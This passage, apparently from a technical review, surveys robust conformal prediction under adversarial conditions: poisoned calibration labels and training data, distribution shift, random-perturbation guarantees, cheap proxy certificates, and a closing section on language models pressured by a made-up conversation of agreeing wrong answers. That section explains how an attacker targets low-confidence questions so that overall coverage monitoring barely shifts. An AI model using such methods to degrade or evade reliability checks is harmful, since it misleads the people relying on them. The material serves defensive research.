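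On CIFAR-10, changing one calibration label lowered the coverage of standard conformal prediction from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. The corrected threshold brought coverage back to about 90% in both cases. On clean data, the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62. (These losses are larger than the counting argument allows for the 100 to 150 calibration images that the paper describes, so this test may have used fewer.)

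Prediction sets are larger when many images are altered. The next table gives Zargarbashi and colleagues' average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, including the correction for Monte Carlo error.

| Radius of calibration attack | Three images altered | All images altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.84 labels | 3.17 labels |
| 0.25 | 1.76 labels | 7.32 labels |

If the attacker may have altered every calibration image, the user has to replace each calibration score with its upper bound, as in the calibration-time defence against test attacks. These guarantees assume clean test images. To guard against both kinds of attack at once, the user combines the higher threshold with conservative scores for the test image.

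Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, also let the attacker insert and delete examples. They use the sum of an image's pixel values to assign it to one of several parts of the calibration set, so inserting or deleting one image affects only one part. Each part gives its own threshold and prediction set, and the final set keeps the labels that enough of these sets contain. With 22 parts and a 90% target, a label has to appear in at least 18 sets. A label that appears in all 22 therefore stays in the final set after any four insertions, deletions or label changes. Altering an image's pixels counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

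On CIFAR-10, more than 93% of the final sets were guaranteed to keep all their labels under four such changes. That figure includes empty sets, which have no labels to lose. The sets averaged 0.94 labels, so at least 6% were empty.

Their proof that the combined sets have 90% coverage on clean data contains a mistake. It assumes the 22 sets are independent, but all of them are built for the same test image, so a true label with an unusually high score tends to be missing from most of them. With nine calibration images in each part, the fewest the method allows, and no tied scores, the true coverage is about 84%. The experiment had about 45 images in each part, and measured coverage was 90.2%.

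Tampering with the training data does not by itself break the coverage guarantee, because calibration happens after training. However, an attacker who knows the calibration images could make the classifier behave differently on them than on new ones. Tampering can also change individual prediction sets a great deal. Scholten and Günnemann train 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and base the score on their votes. With up to four poisoned training examples, only about 34% of the sets were certain to keep all their labels, and the average set had 3.18 labels.

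### A small shift for every image and a large one for a few

Aolaritei and colleagues allow for both small alterations to the test images and some change in where the clean images come from, such as a new camera. Their Lévy–Prokhorov condition requires a pairing of the calibration and test distributions in which at most a share ρ of the pairs are more than ε apart. These distant pairs can include mislabelled images or unfamiliar objects.

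If this condition holds for the scores of true labels, coverage is at least F(q − ε) − ρ, the worst case mentioned earlier, where F(t) is the share of clean scores that are at most t. A clean score of at most q − ε has a partner of at most q unless the two differ by more than ε, which happens in at most a share ρ of the pairs. Coverage falls to this bound when every score rises by ε and a share ρ of the scores still at or below q then moves above it.

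To find a threshold t that keeps coverage at 1 − α, set F(t − ε) − ρ ≥ 1 − α. The smallest such t is

t = (quantile of the clean scores at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε.

The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores, plus ε. In the running example, with α = 0.2, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.20, this is the ninth smallest score plus 0.20, or 0.92. The attacked cat photograph, with scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95, gets the set {cat, dog}. If ρ were 0.2, the threshold would require a tenth score when there are only nine, so every set would contain every label. In general, ρ has to be smaller than α, because otherwise the arbitrary changes alone could use up the whole permitted error. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two corrections for safe planning.

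The value of ε still has to be determined, and for ordinary networks this again requires bounding the score's Lipschitz constant.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their Lévy–Prokhorov method on MNIST and ImageNet by adding uniform random noise between −u and u to every pixel value and replacing a share of the test labels with neighbouring ones. They used three settings, from u = 0.25 with 1% wrong labels to u = 1 with 5%. The score was −log p(y | x) and the target coverage was 90%. Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise and label errors increased, while their method stayed on target. A rival method based on a χ² divergence also stayed on target, but the researchers had to tune it for each setting. The two methods gave sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

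This is good evidence about random noise but not about attacks. The researchers set ε to 2u because an estimated Lipschitz constant gave a very loose bound. The factor of 2 worked, but it was not proven. The images were standardized, so u = 1 is roughly 0.23 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about seven times the usual ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. An attacker allowed perturbations that large would almost certainly raise many of an ordinary network's scores by more than 2.

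Aolaritei and colleagues also tested the method on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs in 182 classes, using test images from cameras at new locations. Some pairs of ε and ρ restored 90% coverage with prediction sets of about seven labels on average. But finding these pairs required the labels of the shifted test images, which a user would not have. They leave the automatic choice of ε and ρ to future work.

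### Coverage under most perturbations

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, weaken the demand in another way. They keep the ball but let chance choose the point. If v is a random perturbation from a fixed distribution on the ball, independent of the image, they require

P(Y ∈ C(X + v)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the image, its label and v.

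The aPRCP algorithm sets its threshold at a quantile of quantiles. The user picks a number s between 0 and α. For each calibration image, the algorithm draws many perturbations, scores the true label on each perturbed copy, and takes the (1 − α)/(1 − α + s) quantile of these scores. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + s)⌉-th smallest of the n resulting quantiles. With α = 0.1, s = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration images, the algorithm takes the 94.7% quantile for each image, and the threshold is the 951st smallest.

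This argument ignores the error from drawing finitely many perturbations. A new image's own quantile is at most the threshold with probability at least 0.95. When it is, at least 94.7% of the perturbations leave the true label in the set. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90.

An easier way to get the same average guarantee is to add one random perturbation to each calibration image and use the ordinary threshold. The perturbed calibration and test images are then exchangeable, so the rank argument applies directly. Using two quantiles also gives a guarantee about individual images: for about 95% of them, the set contains the true label under nearly 95% of the perturbations.

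A worst-case attacker chooses from the remaining 5%. Random draws are a poor guide to how much harm those perturbations can do, because a random perturbation in a high-dimensional space almost never points in a harmful direction. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 pixel values, a random perturbation of length r typically moves the image only about r/55 along any direction fixed beforehand. If the score rises steadily along the attacker's direction and an attack of length r raises it by 0.20, a typical random perturbation of the same length changes it by less than 0.004. This kind of guarantee therefore suits sensor noise better than deliberate attacks.

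Setting s to zero requires each set to be robust to all perturbations, except a subset of probability zero, but no finite sample can confirm this. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a variant intended for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet, standard conformal prediction fell short of its target coverage under attack, while RSCP far exceeded it and produced large sets. The aPRCP methods gave smaller sets than RSCP, with coverage closer to the target. However, their guarantee is weaker, since RSCP's correction is meant for every point in the ball.

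### Approving a single label cheaply

Some users want one label and a warning when an attack could have changed it. Randomized smoothing can do this, but it takes around 2,000 runs of the network per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most of those runs with a check that needs little compute, called a proxy certificate, or ProxC. A simple ProxC passes an image if the network's top probability exceeds a cutoff λ.

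The cheap check will sometimes approve a label that an attack has flipped. ProxC limits how often this happens:

P(the prediction has flipped and the check approves it) ≤ α.

Calibration needs images but no labels. The user runs the compute-intensive certificate on a small set of clean images. If it certifies an image, no attack within the radius can flip the prediction, so the check can safely accept that image. The cutoff λ must be high enough that the check seldom accepts the others. Since the test image may be attacked, the check runs on a noisy copy, and the argument behind RCP1 extends the limit on wrong acceptances from clean images to attacked ones. In the version with one noisy copy per calibration image, the user calibrates for an error of Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) instead of α. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, that is 2.7%. As with RCP1, the attacker must not know the noise in advance.

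The table gives the results for a ResNet on ImageNet with those settings.

| Method | Images approved | Runs to certify | Runs including the choice of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

The paper's headline 1,950-fold saving in computation leaves out the 50 runs that choose the label. With those runs included, smoothing takes about 39 times as much computation as ProxC alone and 2.4 times as much as the combination. ProxC's reported error was 2.29%, below the permitted 5%.

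However, the 5% is a share of all images, not of the approved ones. If an attack left the approval rate at 56%, it could have flipped up to 9% of the approved labels. Smoothing gives a separate guarantee for each image it approves, apart from a small statistical error.

Neither method guarantees that the label is right, as Cullen and colleagues complained. Smoothing approved 70.1% of the images, but only 56.1% were both approved and correctly classified, so about a fifth of the approved labels were wrong before any attack. A conformal set's guarantee is about the true label, but the set may give the user several labels to choose from.

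### When no ball applies

Conformal prediction can also be used with language models that answer multiple-choice questions, where an attacker may be able to reduce coverage without changing the question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on questions each model answered alone, using the HPS score and a 90% target. They then showed the models the same questions after a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 73.9%.

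Coverage fell more on some questions than on others. A system that averaged the four models' probabilities and was calibrated as a whole had 75.7% coverage overall under this pressure, but on questions whose correct answer had only just made it into the set without pressure, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the answers by choosing those on which the system reports the least confidence. Attacking the least confident 10% cut coverage on them from 92.2% to 51.9% but lowered overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so someone monitoring only overall coverage might not notice.

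A certificate for small changes to the question doesn't help, because the question has not changed. If the conversation counts as part of the input, there is no natural radius, because the attacker writes the conversation and can make it as long and as different as they like. Reweighting also fails. If the input is only the question, every weight is 1, and if it includes the conversation, there is no fixed distribution of attacks from which to compute a ratio.

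Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage but increased the average set size from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts on its own only when the set contains a single answer, and otherwise asks a person, handled 44.6% of questions alone with ordinary calibration and no pressure. With the new calibration and pressure, it handled 3.6% alone. The new calibration also requires the defender to know which questions the attacker will target, or to accept larger sets for all of them.
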